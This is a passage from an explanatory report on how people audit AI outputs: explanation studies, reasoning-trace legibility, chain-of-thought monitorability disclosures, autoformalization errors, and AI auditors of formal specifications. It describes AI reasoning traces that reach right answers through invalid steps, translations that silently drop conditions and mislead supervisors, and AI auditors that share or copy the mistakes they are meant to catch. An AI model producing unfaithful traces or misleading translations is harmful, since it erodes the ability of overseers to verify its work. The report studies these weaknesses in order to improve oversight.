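Researchers also have to choose between measuring what people can do and asking them what they think they understand. The two methods can give different results, as with the students who liked e-Proofs but learned no more from them.

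### Longer rules and new terms

A set of rules for the robot might look like this:

```
raining or dark             → poor visibility
poor visibility and crowded → slow
loading bay and crowded     → stop
```

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) gave people rules of this kind about the food and medicine of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants saw a situation, the rules and a recommendation, and judged whether the recommendation followed from the rules. If the rules were the robot's, participants might be told that it is dark and crowded outside the loading bay and that the robot is going slowly. Going slowly follows from the rules, because the first rule gives poor visibility and the second then gives "slow".

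Narayanan and colleagues tested people with rule sets that had 2, 6 or 10 lines and introduced up to five new concepts, such as "poor visibility". Some also repeated terms. Extra lines and new concepts slowed people down much more than repetition did. People seemed to prefer one complicated line, such as "(raining or dark) and crowded → slow", to several simple ones that built on each other, although the researchers had expected new concepts to save time compared with spelling everything out.

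In large Lean projects, many lines depend on other lines. To understand `theorem main : MainStatement`, a reader has to go through 24 declarations. An expert probably finds this less tiring than a newcomer does, since Doshi-Velez and Kim expected experience to affect which ideas a person can handle as a single unit. A mathematician doesn't have to unpack "prime" every time, but a definition that an AI invented for one project is new to experts too.

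A follow-up, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), also found that new concepts slowed people most, followed by length. Of the three tasks it compared, predicting the output was quickest, checking a given output took longer, and working out what would change the output took longest. For the robot, the slowest task might be working out what would have to be different for the robot to go at normal speed. This task is the closest of the three to looking for a dangerous case that the rules allow. The experiments mainly measured time, though the researchers expected people in a hurry to make more mistakes on the slower tasks.

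### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who understand a model better also use it better. Across several experiments, 3,800 participants worked with models that predicted house prices. The models behaved identically except that some used few inputs and others many, and some showed their workings while others hid them.

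People were better at predicting the output of a model that had few inputs and showed its workings. But they were no better at following its advice when that would have helped them, and seeing the workings made them worse at noticing and correcting for the model's large mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra information overloaded participants.

Somebody can understand a model and still miss its mistake. Suppose a model values flats at £5,000 per square metre plus £50,000 per bathroom. It would price a 40-square-metre flat with three bathrooms at £350,000. Anyone can do this sum, and may then feel they have checked the price. To see that the price is far too high, they have to stop and ask why such a small flat has three bathrooms.

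### When explanations make advice easier to check

People who act on an AI's advice need to know when to ignore it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Technical training doesn't necessarily prevent this. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists often misread and put too much trust in the output of tools designed to explain models.

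In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can help when they make an AI's answer much easier to check. They gave people mazes to solve with an AI's help. If the AI only named an exit, people had to solve the maze to check the answer. If it also drew the route, they only had to see whether the line went through a wall. In hard mazes, where an explanation could save a lot of work, it made people less likely to accept wrong answers. In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), Fok and Weld argued that explanations improve decisions only when they help people verify the advice, and that most explanations don't.

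Software can check that a Lean proof is valid, but a valid proof is no use to someone who needed a different statement proved.

More recent work has not settled how much explanations help overall. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which explanations improved accuracy, but also conflicting results about which style of explanation works best. In one experiment on predicting people's incomes, participants who saw similar past cases were more accurate when the AI was right, while those who saw lists of influential features tended to rely on the AI too much when it was wrong.

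The paper includes Bansal's experiment among those where accuracy rose, which is consistent with Bansal's finding about wrong advice. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a person who accepts all its advice will also be right 90% of the time. That may be better than they would do alone, even though they follow every piece of bad advice.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports an experiment on interfaces that explained an AI's advice, including a chatbot-style one. People relied on the AI too much with these interfaces, partly, it seems, because they felt they understood it better and trusted it more. Those who trusted it more were more willing to switch from their own answer to the AI's, whether that corrected a mistake or introduced one. People with a background in machine learning tended to trust the system more, but this doesn't show whether they were better or worse at spotting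 bad advice.

### Errors in a model's written working

Language models now explain many of their answers with a chain of thought, which looks much more like an argument than a list of features does. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well people notice bad arguments. Each of 800 crowdworkers saw a picture, a short description, and an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour shown was morally acceptable, with its reasoning. The reasoning was either sound or contained one error that the researchers had planted.

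Suppose the picture shows a man unlocking a bicycle with a key, and the sound reasoning is that the key fits, so the bicycle is probably his, so he may take it. The planted errors would look something like this:

| Reasoning | Bicycle example | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | As above | 16% |
| Missing step | The man is taking a bicycle, so his behaviour is acceptable | 39% |
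| Contradiction | The key fits the lock, but he has no key | 69% |
| Invented detail | The owner is standing next to him and waving | 66% |

People found missing steps hardest to notice. They were only about two and a half times as likely to report an error when a step was missing as when nothing was wrong. They didn't have to say what the error was, so some who correctly reported one may have been objecting to something else.

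People's trust in the system depended mostly on whether they agreed with its verdict. The correlation between trust and agreement was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the reasoning used words such as "definitely" and "obvious", the odds that a reader would report an error were about 40% lower than with a neutral tone. Readers didn't report trusting the system any more, so a survey asking only about trust would have missed this effect.

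Park and colleagues chose moral questions as a worst case, because readers have strong opinions and no agreed answer to check against. The results might be better for arithmetic. But missing steps were also the most common error in the unedited reasoning of six AI models, and models that tried to find the planted errors had trouble with missing steps too.

Lean's kernel rejects a proof with a missing step, so formal proofs eliminate the kind of error that these readers were worst at finding.

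### The traces people like best

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) compared how people rate reasoning traces with how useful the traces are for training models. They used questions about dates, including one that lists a man's jobs and asks where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University. He was there from 1965 to 1966, so the answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975.

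They used four kinds of trace. One was DeepSeek R1's raw working, from questions it had answered correctly. Another AI model wrote summaries and explanations of this working. The fourth kind came from a simple algorithm, which named the relation between the dates ("during") and copied out the relevant fact. On the website Prolific, 100 people each rated five examples of one kind:

| Rating from 1 to 5 | R1's raw trace | Summary | Explanation | Algorithm's trace |
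|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| It helped me understand why the model reached its conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

R1's raw traces did worst on every measure, and the algorithm's traces did best on all the measures of interpretability. (*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* is a shorter report of the same ratings, so it doesn't confirm them independently.)

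The traces ranked in nearly the opposite order as training data. Bhambri and colleagues trained four small models on questions paired with each kind of trace, and three of the four answered new questions most accurately after training on R1's raw traces. The algorithm's traces, which people liked best, gave the worst results. A developer who cares only about accuracy therefore has little reason to train on the traces that people find clearest.

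The ratings don't show that people could use the traces, because nobody had to predict an answer or find a mistake. People may have rated the algorithm's traces highly because they were only a couple of sentences long. The rating of 4.86 for understanding why the model reached its conclusion is especially odd, because the algorithm, not a model, built that reasoning from the question and the correct answer. The ratings measured what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, not faithfulness.

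### Redrawing long traces

Software could organise raw traces that are too long to read. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to divide R1's traces into phases, such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and checking it, and to summarise each phase. Users could see the phases as blocks or along a timeline, and click through to the original text.

Each of 18 participants studied three problems, one as plain text and one with each display:

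| Measure | Plain text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of their summary of the model's strategy (median, from 0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Found the step where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Correctly judged whether the answer was right | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Workload (median, from 0 to 100) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |

All but one participant preferred a visual display, and workload was significantly lower with the blocks than with plain text. But neither display helped people judge whether the answer was right. The problems were easy, so there was little room to improve. For example, most adults can work out without a trace how many hair clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May.

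Felder and colleagues report only one significant improvement in comprehension, which was in participants' estimates of how much of the trace the model had spent checking its work. The estimates were typically off by 14.6 percentage points with plain text and by 0.3 with either display. This improvement is less impressive than it sounds because both displays showed the percentage.

The displays showed how much of a trace was checking or revision, which is often hard to see in plain text. These steps made up 65% of the steps in the trace about Natalia and 88% in one about medieval history. One participant noticed that the model had solved all three problems by the end of the second phase. An auditor could use this information to decide which part to read closely, though a summary might also lead them to skip a part that contains a mistake.

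*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a system for finding mistakes in reasoning traces. Its designers first surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, who described raw traces as too long and repetitive. Four of the nine couldn't connect the premises to the conclusions. ReasonDiag marks suspicious steps and draws lines from each step to the ones it depends on.

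ReasonDiag uses separate checks for facts and logic. Suppose a model is asked how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025, and its reasoning gives the launch year as 1992 and calculates 2025 − 1992 = 33. The subtraction follows from the premise, so it passes the logic check. But Hubble was launched in 1990, and only a search for outside evidence will catch that mistake. If the search finds conflicting evidence or none, ReasonDiag marks the step as an error and leaves the user to decide.

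The logic check relies on a language model to translate each step into formulas for a solver, so a mistranslation could make a bad step look valid, as it sometimes did in LeanSide. Chen and colleagues concluded from two case studies and interviews with 16 people that the system helps users find errors and their causes. An experiment that counted the errors people found with and without it would be stronger evidence.

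### Scoring legibility

Developers can't recruit readers for every trace a model writes, so they use another model to grade legibility. Emmons and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, published a rubric that gives separate scores from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage. Its instructions include examples based on a right-angled triangle with short sides of 3 and 4, whose longest side is 5:

| Working | Legibility | Coverage |
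|---|---|---|
| Cites Pythagoras's theorem and does the calculation | 4 | 4 |
| The same in German, when the question was in English | 0 | 4 |
| Says only that √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Describes clouds shaped like the numbers and a bird singing about 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Does the correct calculation, then wrongly "corrects" it with a made-up law, but answers 5 | 4 | 4 |

As the last row shows, reasoning can count as legible even if it is nonsense, provided a reader can follow it. The rubric also doesn't penalise length or dead ends. This helps explain why R1 got almost full marks for legibility although people found its traces frustrating. Under the same rubric, a Lean proof given in answer to a question in English would presumably score very low for legibility but could still get full marks for coverage.

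Emmons and colleagues tested the grader by making good traces harder to read. When they encoded the text or rewrote it in a fictional language, the legibility score fell to half or less. They also wrote versions of a chemistry solution with increasingly flowery or nonsensical language, and adjusted the grader's instructions until its scores matched what they expected. These tests show that the grader can detect gibberish, but not that people can follow the traces it rates as legible, since nobody asked readers to try.

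The choice of grader also affects the result. The Qwen3 model's score fell from 97.3% to 93.6% when Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader.

The rubric leaves unclear how much its imagined reader knows. The grader has to judge whether "a typical, unaided human" could follow the reasoning, and the published definition adds that this person has the same language ability as the user. But the test questions included graduate-level science, and a typical person couldn't follow a correct solution to those in any language, so the grader must be scoring for a reader who knows the subject. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with coverage, where the grader's own ability affects which steps it treats as too obvious to state.

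*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish scores like these with each major model. Companies would report average legibility, from 0 to 4, for different types of task, using an AI grader calibrated against human ratings. An earlier version of the proposal would have measured only how much of a trace was in human language, so grammatical nonsense that should fail the new test could have passed.

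Google DeepMind already reports legibility in roughly this form. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish evidence, but they define and measure legibility differently, so readers can't easily compare companies. Like Google DeepMind's rubric, the proposed one specifies how well the reader knows the language but not how well they know the subject, so a company could report a high score for reasoning about virology that only virologists can follow.

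*CLORE* (2026) scores legibility by averaging three AI judges' estimates of what percentage of a trace is illegible or irrelevant. A clear but irrelevant digression would count against a model here, but the trace could still get full marks under Google DeepMind's rubric. Neither method measures whether a reader could find an error.

### Right answers with invalid working

A legible trace that ends in the right answer can still contain wrong intermediate steps. Checking ordinary prose for these errors is slow, so *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of artificial maths problems called iGSM. The program that generates each problem also records which quantities each step should use, so software can check a model's working line by line, much as a kernel checks a proof.

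In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 of another organ. To find the number of organs per manatee, a model should add the 21 glands to the 18 other organs. If it adds the 21 manatees to the 18 other organs instead, the total is still 39. The arithmetic and the final answer are correct, but the step makes no sense because it counts manatees as organs.

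Puduppully and colleagues trained a small model on problems of up to 15 operations, always with valid working. On problems of that size, it nearly always gave right answers with valid working. On problems with 23 operations, it got 58% of the answers right, but 31.6% of those right answers came with invalid working. More than half of the invalid traces had correct grammar and arithmetic, like the manatee example, so a reader who checked only the sums would have approved them.

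Another model in the study was trained on traces from unrelated problems. It never produced a valid trace, but it correctly answered 82% of problems within the training range. It mostly succeeded on short problems, and on problems beyond the training range it did little better than a program that always answers zero.

These models are tiny by current standards, and an invalid trace doesn't prove that a model did no useful reasoning internally. But Bhambri and colleagues found a similar gap when ordinary language models answered questions about short stories. After training on correct traces, two models each answered 94% of the questions correctly, but the supporting facts in their traces were right only 25% of the time.

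The software that checked the iGSM traces verified that each step used the right quantities and that the arithmetic was correct, but not that the step combined the quantities in the right way. A model could multiply two numbers it should have added, get the wrong answer, and still pass.

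## Plain-language translations and AI auditors

People who can't read a formal statement can check a substitute, such as an English version, a drawing, a set of examples, or a second AI's verdict, but each of these leaves something out.

### Translating a formula back into English

In back-translation, a formula goes into a language model and an English sentence comes out. Suppose an AI has written this rule for the delivery robot:

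`G ((person ∧ moving) → X still)`

A second model translates it as "Whenever a person is in front of the robot, the robot is standing still one second later." The supervisor wanted exactly that, so the supervisor approves the rule. But the translator has dropped a condition. The formula requires the robot to be still only if it was moving a second earlier, so it permits this:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
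|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in front | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robot | Moving | Still | Moving | Still |

The robot stops for a second and then drives at the person again. The missing words, "and the robot is moving", look redundant because a stationary robot doesn't need to stop. A model producing fluent prose could easily leave them out.

Proof software checks the formula but not the English sentence that explains it, so nobody has proved that the sentence is faithful. The supervisor can't read the formula and so can't check the sentence against it. An unfaithful sentence could mislead the supervisor, as comments that left out a condition seemed to mislead readers in Kaufman's experiment.

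Some projects also use a model to compare the translation with the original. *FMC* (2025) describes a system that translates competition problems into Lean, has the model DeepSeek-R1 translate them back, and checks whether the two English versions agree. The reasoning is that models translate out of Lean better than into it, and that comparing two English texts is fairly easy. But Wang and colleagues, who classified misformalisations, warn that back-translation can hide an error by making a wrong formula seem to match its source. In the robot example, a wrong formula is translated into the right sentence.

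*Symbolic Informalization* (2026) describes a different approach, in which fixed rules turn each piece of notation into words. If the rules cover the whole formal language, the translation can't leave out a condition. For the robot, they might produce "always, if a person is in front of the robot and the robot is moving, then the robot is still at the next step". Such translations have a reputation for being stiff, but stiff wording is a smaller problem for an auditor than an omission.

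A translation can also keep every symbol and still mislead. The distance rule `gap t - 5 ≥ 0` would become "the gap minus 5 is at least 0", and a reader who didn't know that Lean's subtraction stops at zero would approve the rule.

### Translating there and back

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) adds one more translation. A model turns a requirement into a formula, turns the formula into English, and turns that English into a second formula without seeing the first. A solver, a program that can decide whether two formulas are equivalent, then compares them. In the robot example, the second formula would be `G (person → X still)`. The solver would detect the difference and could produce the table above as a case where one formula is true and the other false.

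The round trip doesn't catch some mistakes. If the first formula is wrong and the English version describes it accurately, the second formula repeats the mistake and the solver finds no difference. The supervisor then has to notice that the English differs from the original request. The model may also read its own English in an unusual way. If it wrote "the robot stops one second later", it might take "stops" to imply that the robot had been moving, and add that condition to the second formula even though the English left it out. The formulas would agree, but the supervisor would have understood the sentence differently. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that agreement doesn't guarantee a correct formula.

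The method was tested on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. When the formulas disagreed, a model diagnosed which translation was wrong and tried to repair it, up to three times. The rules that still failed had 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as those that passed. This is some evidence that the check works, though a smaller language model measured the drift, rather than a lawyer. The diagnosis was the weakest part. Targeted repair no longer did better than simpler methods when GPT-5.2 handled every step, but it did better again when Claude took over only the diagnosis.

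### How often AI translations get the meaning wrong

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on making AI agents safe with formal methods. They concluded that writing the specification is the bottleneck, because models usually get the grammar right but often get the meaning wrong. Their main example concerns PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) tested models on TLA+, a language that Amazon and Microsoft use to check the design of large computer systems. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate 15 real software requirements five times each.

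| Translation from English into | Models | Correct grammar | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDDL | GPT-4o | 96.1% | 24.8% |
| PDDL | Best specially trained model | – | 34.2% |
| TLA+ | 25 open-weight models | 24.9% | 8.6% |
| Linear temporal logic | Six models from 2025 | – | 63% to 83% |

These percentages aren't comparable. For TLA+, "correct meaning" only means that a model checker ran the specification and found no problem. The TLA+ row also covers only one of four ways of prompting the models. The other three scored zero, partly because of faults in the test set-up. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and today's models probably do much better, as they seem to on Lean translations of textbook statements. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main findings the lowest certainty rating.

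All the figures are for translation into a formal language. None of these studies measured translation from a formal language back into plain language, which anyone reading a back-translation depends on.

The kinds of mistake will probably stay the same for longer than the percentages. The most common mistake in Newcomb and Ochoa's 450 formulas was leaving out part of the requirement, which occurred 32 times. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also lists forgotten clauses among models' mistakes.

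The hardest requirement was that operators may override an automatic setting manually except during two conditions called EMCON and HERO. Only about 5 of the 30 translations were right, and four of the six models failed on all five attempts. A typical wrong formula, with words in place of its letters, was:

`G ((automatic ∧ ¬EMCON ∧ ¬HERO) → X override_allowed)`

The formula means that if the setting is automatic and neither condition holds, the system must allow an override at the next step. During EMCON the "if" part is false, so the formula doesn't stop the system from allowing an override then too. A fluent back-translation would probably be "manual override is allowed except during EMCON and HERO", which matches the original requirement.

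### Timeline drawings

The models in this study also wrote a paragraph or two explaining each formula. Newcomb and Ochoa found these explanations helpful but doubted they would be enough for non-experts. They recommend ltl2timeline, a tool that draws when each condition in a temporal formula has to hold. The tool works from the formula itself, so it can't repeat a model's misunderstanding of it. They didn't test the drawings on readers.

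Their sample drawing shows one model's formula for the first requirement, `(f ∨ ¬a) → X e`. It has no G, so it applies only to the first moment. Newcomb and Ochoa marked all 30 translations of this requirement as correct, but if the engineers wanted it to hold throughout, as they usually do, this formula is too weak. A timeline should make that easier to see, since it would have nothing to mark after the second step.

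Timelines are best at showing one event following another. An "if … then" rule is harder to draw because it also permits every run in which the "if" part is false. A drawing of the faulty robot rule would presumably show a person and a moving robot, followed by a still robot, which is what the supervisor expects. It would leave the other seconds blank, including the dangerous one.

### Examples and counterexamples

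A supervisor who can't read the robot's formula can still see from the four-second table that the robot is dangerous. This kind of translation turns a formula into a specific example. Software can check that the formula permits the example, which prevents the mistranslations that are possible with a sentence. But each example shows the reader only one case. The sliders in Explorable Proofs let readers choose their own cases, which helps only if they think of the right ones.

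Choosing a useful example is easier when there are two or more candidate formulas, because a solver can look for a case that separates them. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, work through the requirement "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A model might formalise "authenticated" in several ways:

1. Both computers present certificates, and the request carries a signed payment token.
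2. Both computers present certificates, and the request comes from an approved address.
3. Both computers present certificates.
4. The request carries some valid credential, such as a password-like key.

A solver sorts these candidates by strength. The first two each imply the third, and the third implies the fourth. The system starts from a strict candidate that is sufficient and asks at each step whether the extra cases the next candidate admits would still satisfy the requirement. Between the third and fourth candidates, the question is roughly whether a request with a key but no certificates counts as authenticated.

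A language model answered these questions in the experiments, but a security manager who couldn't read the formulas could answer them too, probably better than they could judge whether formula 3 captures the policy. When the candidates leave the meaning open, the system also produces a formula that describes exactly the disputed situations, which shows what someone would need to ask.

### Two systems for non-specialists

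*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that helps people plan things such as a dinner party or a week of appointments. GPT-4 extracts rules from the user's request and translates them into temporal logic, then back into English. The user ticks the rules that look right and sets how strictly each one applies. A model checker then tests GPT-4's plan against those rules.

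The paper's own templates show how the English and the logic can come apart. One pairs "There is a dinner party on Wednesday 6:00PM" with this formula:

`G (Wednesday ∧ 6:00PM) → F dinnerParty`

Even on the most generous reading, it requires only that the party happen some time after six on Wednesday, so a party on Friday would do. Another template is for a cleaning robot that should work until it finishes or its battery runs out. Its formula requires the robot to work only until it finishes or the battery is *not* dead, so a robot with a charged battery never has to start. This may be a misprint, but a user who saw only the English would tick the box either way.

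Lee and colleagues tested VeriPlan with twelve people, who each tried two planning problems with the full system and with versions that lacked some of its features. Participants rated the full system significantly higher than the version without the rule translator for performance, usefulness and satisfaction. All twelve said checking the rules gave them a sense of control. Five gave up early on the version without the translator because the system kept getting their rules wrong and they couldn't fix them. The ratings show that people want to check such rules, but Lee and colleagues didn't measure whether participants noticed when a ticked rule differed from its formula.

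Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks serve a similar purpose for businesses. A company uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and language models turn it into formal rules. When a chatbot answers a question about the handbook, models translate the exchange into logic and a solver tests it against the rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, part of the documentation from Amazon's cloud business, gives this example:

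`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

It means that a full-time employee who has worked for more than 12 months is eligible for parental leave. For people who don't know formal logic, the product writes a "fidelity report", which splits the handbook into numbered statements, links each rule to the statements behind it, and scores the rules for coverage and accuracy. Reviewers can then work from wording they already know, as AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) points out. The product also generates test questions and answers from the document, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025).

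Suppose a part-time employee with 18 months' service asks whether they are eligible for parental leave and the chatbot says yes. This answer doesn't break the rule, which requires nothing for part-time staff, just as the override formula required nothing during EMCON. But a manager who has read the English version may assume that it does. If no other rule covers part-time staff, the product will label the answer "satisfiable", meaning the rules neither prove nor contradict it. It then gives one scenario in which the employee is eligible and one in which they aren't. Even a manager who knows no logic should notice from the first scenario that a rule is missing.

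These scenarios can include only facts that the formal rules have a variable for. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the rules have no variable for whether a note is fake, the solver may accept the claim. The product will probably list the fake note among the things it couldn't translate, so a careful reader could notice the problem. AWS warns that the translation step may contain errors, but its documentation reports no test of whether non-specialists find wrong rules with these aids.

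### The case for AI auditors and the case against

An AI auditor takes the original request and the formal statement and reports whether they match. The best argument for using one is that it can find mistakes specialists miss, as the AI audits of AnnalsChallenge did. It can also look up every definition and try many special cases without getting tired. Somebody who can't read the statement or afford a specialist may have no other way to get an audit.

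The main argument against relying on AI auditors alone is that they may share the mistakes of the AI they audit. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, asked a model 30 times to specify a function that finds the last place in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it. The function should return −1 only if there is no such place. Only five of the 30 specifications were right, while eight made the same mistake of always allowing −1, so a vote among them would choose the wrong specification.

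Using models from different companies doesn't necessarily solve this, since four of the six models never got the override requirement right. Amazon's product gives each translation a confidence score, the share of the product's models that agree on the meaning. If its models all misunderstand a sentence in the same way, the score will be a perfect 1.0.

An AI can also copy mistakes from the program it is supposed to check. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave models a requirement and a C program, without telling them whether the program was correct, and asked for a formal specification. 903 of the 1,403 programs were wrong. Some wrong programs passed verification because the specification was too weak to expose the bug or because the model had copied the bug into it. More elaborate prompting didn't fully solve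 the problem. A method that reasoned about the programs in ordinary language better predicted which ones met their requirements.

Developers can make shared mistakes less likely. Dai and colleagues have a model write each specification in two specially constructed languages, so that it can't reuse the same structure, and accept the result only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. Of the accepted specifications, those that allowed every correct answer rejected 98.6% of buggy programs on one set of programming tasks and 96.2% on another. The figures for the best alternative were 92.8% and 78.3%.

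Acar and Goldweber's step-by-step method, which asks a model narrow questions, also helps. Experts checked whether the formulas chosen for 20 security requirements would let a violation through. Majority voting chose an unsafe formula for five requirements, and the step-by-step method for none. Without the step-by-step structure, the same model chose an unsafe formula for five requirements and rejected every candidate for another six. Acar and Goldweber proved that their method is safe if the model never wrongly answers yes, but models sometimes do. They confirmed three unsafe choices by hand among 152 further requirements, but inspected only the cases that another AI had flagged.

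### Checks that need no trust in the auditor

An AI auditor's objection to a specification is easier to check than its approval, because an objection can come with a counterexample that anyone can run, while an approval comes with no comparable test. For the list function, an AI could point to the list [6, 0, 1, 2, 3]. The 0 is smaller than the 6 before it, so the answer should be 1, counting positions from 0, but the specification also accepts −1. Running this case confirms the problem regardless of how reliable the AI is.

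In *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, Hickey (2026) proposes running several such checks automatically before a person sees a specification. One looks for hidden axioms. Another requires a proof that at least one case meets the specification's conditions, which rules out contradictory assumptions. A third plants bugs in the program and confirms that the proof then fails. The fourth has a separate AI write concrete cases from the original English request, and the system must prove that the specification gives the right result for each. A person can read these cases without trusting the AI that chose them.

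The faulty robot rule would pass some of these checks:

| Check | Result for `G ((person ∧ moving) → X still)` |
|---|---|
| Hidden axioms | Passes |
| A case that meets the conditions | Passes: a robot can be moving with a person in front and then stop |
| Planted bug: the robot sets off again after one second | Fails: the buggy robot still satisfies the rule |
| Concrete case: a person stays in front for three seconds | Fails: the rule doesn't require the robot to remain still |

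The last two checks find the mistake only if the software happens to try that bug or that case. A planted bug that survives also isn't always a problem. For example, a robot that waited an extra two seconds after the person left would still satisfy the rule, and the supervisor might be happy with that.

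## Who ends up doing the audit

Auditing a formal trace usually takes several people, and the result depends on how they divide the work. In a warehouse, for example, only the supervisor can decide whether a robot may wait two extra seconds after a person has left, but the supervisor can't read the formula that permits the wait. A specialist who can read it may never have seen the warehouse.

### Five jobs

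| Job | For the delivery robot | Knowledge it takes | What a non-specialist can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the property | Nobody gets hurt, and parcels arrive | The warehouse, and which risks are acceptable | Nearly all of it |
| Write it formally | `G (person → X still)` | Temporal logic or Lean | Describe cases the rule must allow or forbid |
| Confirm that it matches | Look for dangerous behaviour that the rule permits | The warehouse and the logic | Judge specific runs |
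| Run the checker | Build the proof and list its axioms | Basic computing, and sometimes a very large computer | All of it, with instructions |
| Rely on the result | Let the robot into the aisles | Whom to trust, and for what | Ask who checked each part |

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes between the property people care about, the specification, the program and what happens in reality, and treats the gaps between them as a serious difficulty. The warehouse manager can state the property "nobody gets hurt". The formula replaces it with a claim about where the robot is after one second, and somebody has to decide whether that claim is close enough to the property.

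The speaker's own software, Hypothesis, doesn't require the specification. People write the property as something like an ordinary test, and the software runs the program on many inputs to look for one that fails the test. A manager could dictate a test like this to a programmer, for example, one checking that the robot never touches anyone in a simulated warehouse. Testing may find a dangerous run, but it can't prove that there are none.

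A manager can also help check the formula by listing runs that it must forbid. Suppose the accident book records a robot that stopped for someone picking up a parcel, then moved off while they were still bending down. Software can check whether `G ((person ∧ moving) → X still)` forbids this run. It doesn't, so the manager has found a mistake in a formula they can't read. People in the MIT experiments had to imagine the bad cases and often failed, whereas a manager can take some from records of accidents and near misses. Those records won't include accidents that haven't happened. The manager also needs to list a few successful deliveries that the formula must allow, because otherwise a formula that never lets the robot move would pass.

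Running the checker mostly means following instructions. The Lean community's checklist covers whether the code is in a proper project, whether the project builds without errors, whether the build includes the file with the main theorem, and whether the proof uses only the standard axioms. The file has to be confirmed because Lean can build a project successfully without checking the theorem. Anyone comfortable with a command line can do these four checks, but the last item on the list, whether the work proves what its author says it does, needs a specialist.

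People can split the work of writing a proof into small parts. In a comment that Cook reposted on a mathematics blog, Terence Tao described Lean projects in which some contributors prove a small piece without understanding the whole argument, mathematicians plan the argument without knowing how Lean works, and Lean experts improve the code without knowing the subject. Alex Kontorovich told the Simons Foundation that software engineers with a few free hours at weekends had proved parts of one large project.

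This works because the kernel checks that the pieces fit together. There is no similar check when a manager's knowledge of the warehouse has to be combined with a logician's knowledge of the formula. The logician can ask whether the robot may move while somebody is still in front of it, but only after noticing that the formula doesn't specify this.

### How many people can read the notation

The best figures are for Lean, and they count different things:

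| Figure | Date | Problem with it |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 installs of Lean's add-on for the code editor VS Code | September 2025 | Includes people who tried Lean once |
| About 12,000 accounts on the community's forum | August 2025 | Includes inactive members and leaves out users who never joined |
| Over 50 university courses | May 2025 | Gives no number of students |

The figures for installs and courses come from Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. The forum figure comes from *Are there many Lean users now?* (2025), a discussion on that forum. One participant, Shreyas Srinivas, warned that the installs included two or three dozen of Srinivas's own virtual machines and everyone who had installed Lean for a workshop and never opened it again. Srinivas added that the total would be impressive even if only 20% came from active users.

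Nobody has measured that share, but 20% of 100,000 is 20,000, which is at least the same order of magnitude as the forum's membership. In *The State of Lean*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), reported another 17,000 installs in the last quarter of 2025. If installs continued at that rate, the same calculation would give about 35,000 active users now. A reasonable guess is between 10,000 and 40,000 active users, and the year's famous proofs may have pushed the number higher.

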